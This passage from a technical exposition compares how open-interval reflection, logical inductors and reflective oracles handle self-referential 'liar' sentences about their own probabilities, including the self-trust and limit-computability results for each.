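- if aₙ + δₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then ℙₙ(aₙ < Pₙ('φₙ') < bₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
- if ℙₙ(φₙ) ≤ aₙ − δₙ or ℙₙ(φₙ) ≥ bₙ + δₙ, then ℙₙ(aₙ < Pₙ('φₙ') < bₙ) < εₙ.

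The condition for prices inside the interval corresponds to open-interval reflection, and the condition for prices outside it corresponds to the closed converse. The table compares them for the interval (0.6, 0.8) on a day when the margin δₙ is 0.01.

| Actual probability or price of φ | Probability of "between 0.6 and 0.8" under open-interval reflection | Price of "between 0.6 and 0.8" in a logical inductor |
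|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | above 1 − εₙ |
| 0.795 | 1 | no guarantee until δₙ is below 0.005 |
| 0.8 | not determined by the principle | no guarantee on any day |
| 0.805 | 0 | no guarantee until δₙ is at most 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0 | below εₙ |

The margin δₙ corresponds to the infinitesimal. An infinitesimal is smaller than 1/k for every positive whole number k. The margin is an ordinary positive number every day, but for each k it eventually falls below 1/k and stays there. This resembles Fallenstein's suggestion that a nonstandard value could represent an endless series of approximations, except that here the series is a sequence of days. The other error, εₙ, has no counterpart in open-interval reflection, which requires full certainty.

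The theorem gives no rate at which εₙ shrinks, so εₙ could be above 1 for the first million days, and the two conditions would guarantee nothing during that time. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a single sentence on a single day. A logical inductor becomes accurate about a pattern of statements, such as "today's price of φ is above 0.7", as it has more days to learn the pattern.

### The daily liar

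For each day n, let Gₙ be a sentence for which the theory proves

Gₙ ↔ Pₙ('Gₙ') < p,

where p is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. Each sentence concerns its own price on its own day. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that ℙₙ(Gₙ) converges to p.

Yet every Gₙ is either true or false, because its price on day n is a definite number. With p = 0.8, Gₙ is true if that price is 0.79999 and false if it is 0.8 or 0.80001. The price has to be close to 0.8 only on day n. Once that day is over, anyone with enough computing power can find out whether Gₙ is true, and its later prices converge to 1 or 0.

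Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give a human version in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how confident you are that, at exactly 10 tomorrow morning, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent. Strong confidence at that time would make the claim false, while strong doubt would make it true. Your confidence should therefore end up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that level, and you should think there is about an 80 per cent chance that the scan will show the claim to be true.

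A large gap between the price of Gₙ and 0.8 can't keep recurring. If the price were 0.7 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and make 30 cents a share. If it were 0.9, a trader could sell at 90 cents and never have to pay out.

To protect the market from traders who exploit tiny gaps, the size of an order must depend continuously on the price. A share bought at 0.79999 still pays $1, a profit of about 20 cents, and a share sold at 0.80001 brings in about 80 cents and pays out nothing, but continuity limits how many shares a trader can trade at those prices. Suppose a trader buys one share at 0.79, sells one at 0.81, and changes its order evenly in between. At a price x in this range it buys (0.8 − x)/0.01 shares. At 0.79999 that is a thousandth of a share, which earns 0.02 cents. A trader with a steeper response would earn more at that price, but the program that sets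 the prices first takes the traders' strategies into account. It uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the traders' combined orders are almost zero, except perhaps for orders to buy at close to $1 or sell at close to $0.

Ignoring the price doesn't help either. A trader who buys one share of Gₙ every day gains about 20 cents when it is true and loses about 80 cents when it is false, so she breaks even if it is true on 80 per cent of days. Her orders also affect the price. If she buys 0.1 shares every day alongside the continuous trader, their orders cancel at a price of 0.801, where Gₙ is false and she loses money. If she sells 0.1 shares every day instead, the price moves to 0.799, where Gₙ is true and she loses again. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences among G₁, …, Gₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent.

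If traders could react to exact prices, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 0.8 and sell one whenever it was 0.8 or above. Every purchase would cost less than 80 cents and pay $1, and every sale would bring in at least 80 cents and cost nothing. The trader could wait for the theorem prover to settle each bet before making the next, so it would gain at least 20 cents per bet and never risk more than 80 cents. This strategy would work against any sequence of prices, so logical inductors would not exist.

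### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor can also have expectations about its future prices. Let f(n) be some day after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues state that, as n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the inductor's expectation, on day n, of the price of φₙ on day f(n). This property is weaker than trust. Suppose φ's price today is 0.5, and the reasoner is certain that its later price will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The expected later price is 0.5, as required, although the reasoner expects its later self to get the answer exactly wrong.

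Real trust would be closer to the conditional forms of reflection, in which the probability of φ now, given that its later price will be above p, should be at least about p. But a liar about the later price, a sentence Fₙ equivalent to "P_f(n)('Fₙ') < p", causes the same trouble here as it did for those forms, because Fₙ is false whenever its later price is above p. Conditioning on the later price gives today's reasoner information that its later self couldn't use when setting that price.

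The size of the failure is easy to calculate for p = 0.5 and the condition that the later price is at least 0.5. The sharp rule would require

ℙₙ(Fₙ and P_f(n)('Fₙ') ≥ 0.5) ≥ 0.5 × ℙₙ(P_f(n)('Fₙ') ≥ 0.5),

up to an error that tends to 0. The theory refutes the conjunction on the left, so its price tends to 0. The condition on the right is equivalent to ¬Fₙ, whose price tends to 0.5, so the right-hand side tends to 0.25.

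The self-trust theorem replaces the sharp test "above p" with a ramp. The ramp has value 0 for later prices up to p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at p + δ, for some positive δ. In place of a conditional probability, the theorem compares two expected values:

Eₙ(truth value of φₙ × ramp) ≥ p × Eₙ(ramp),

again up to an error that tends to 0. Here Eₙ is the expectation on day n, and the truth value is 1 or 0. The bound p and the width δ may also vary from day to day.

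For the liar Fₙ with threshold 0.5, the later price converges to 0.5. A ramp from 0.5 to 0.51 is 0 at that price, so both sides of the inequality tend to 0 and it holds. A ramp from 0.48 to 0.49 is 1 near 0.5, so the left side tends to 0.5 and the right side to 0.48, and the inequality holds again. The reasoner therefore trusts its later price for the liar to within a small margin, but if it learned that the later price would be exactly 0.5, it would give the liar a probability near 0. The inequality with the ramp still rules out the reasoner that expects to get φ exactly wrong. For that reasoner, the ramp is 1 only if φ is false, so the left side is 0 while the right side is p/2.

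### Oracles that answer at random

Reflective oracles, introduced earlier to handle programs that ask about their own output, need no margin. When asked whether a program that always halts outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. The liar program for p = 0.8 asks this question about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer, so it outputs 1 with probability 0.8. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the version with p = 1/2 to show that every reflective oracle must answer this question yes or no with equal probability, because any fixed answer would be wrong.

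A program can use the oracle to find a probability to any precision by repeatedly halving the range. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine how this search behaves when the true value is exactly 1/2, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The oracle may then answer the first question, which is about 1/2, either way. If it answers "above", the search continues with 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, converging to 1/2 from above, and if it answers "below", the search converges to 1/2 from below. In both cases, no finite number of questions establishes that the value is exactly 1/2. Wyeth and his co-authors point out that this prevents a liar from producing a contradiction.

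The boundary is wider for programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows the oracle to answer arbitrarily for every p from 0.3 to 0.5, so two searches may end at different values. The 2025 paper's stricter definition requires the oracle to have a single crossover point somewhere in that range and allows it to randomize only there, so the search always leads to the same value.

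Random answers also limit what an oracle reveals. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, and that reflective oracles therefore can't solve the halting problem. If they could, a program could compute the odds of the oracle's answer to a question about that program, then output whichever result those odds made less likely. The program's output would be fixed, so the oracle would have to give a fixed answer, which would be wrong. A program can still estimate the odds by asking the oracle many times. This causes no contradiction, because the estimate is random and the chance of each result changes continuously with the odds.

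The most recent work, Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), studies a predictor that uses such an oracle to forecast the next bit of an infinite sequence. In a sequence designed to defeat this predictor, the next bit is 1 exactly when the forecast probability of a 1 is below 1/2. Forecasts below 1/2 are then too low by more than 1/2, and all others are too high by at least 1/2. If we sort the forecasts with the sharp test "below 1/2", the average error in at least one group never gets smaller than 1/2.

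Kusum therefore weights the forecasts by a computable function of their value, such as the ramp used for logical inductors. A program has access to a forecast only through approximations, so any function it can compute from them must be continuous. On every sequence, the weighted average error tends to 0 if the total weight grows without limit. This implies that the forecasts for the hostile sequence converge to 1/2. If forecasts below 0.49 kept recurring, a ramp that gave weight only to forecasts below 1/2 would produce an average error above 1/2. Forecasts for the daily liar behave the same way, and in both cases every forecast can be on the wrong side of the threshold.

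### What each device gives up

All three devices give the liar with threshold 0.8 the same number, but the number measures something different in each case.

| | Open-interval reflection | Logical inductor | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the boundary | No requirement | No guarantee within a shrinking margin | Random answers allowed |
| Meaning of the 80 per cent | Weight of the models with P('G') below 0.8 | Proportion of days with a price below 0.8, to which the record keeps returning | Chance that the liar program outputs 1 |
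| Away from the boundary | Certain and correct | Nearly certain and correct, eventually | Correct every time |
| Can a program produce it? | Only in the limit | Yes | Only in the limit |

Exempting the endpoints from reflection preserves coherence and full certainty, but ℙ is then not computable. ℙ is also certain of some false statements about exact values, such as "P('G') < 1" for the liar with threshold 1. A logical inductor does not permanently hold such a false belief about a particular day's price, because the theorem prover eventually proves what that price was.

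Only the shrinking margin yields a program we could run, at least in principle, but we lose coherence on any given day and any useful bound on when the errors become small. Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm impractical partly for this reason. A theorem about the long run doesn't help someone who needs to rely on today's price for one particular sentence.

Reflective oracles avoid the wait, which makes them convenient for describing players who predict each other, but their answers are not always fixed. We can also only ask an oracle about the outputs of programs, whereas ℙ and a logical inductor assign probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic. For example, we can ask about a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one. But if there is no counterexample, the program never halts, and the oracle may give any answer.
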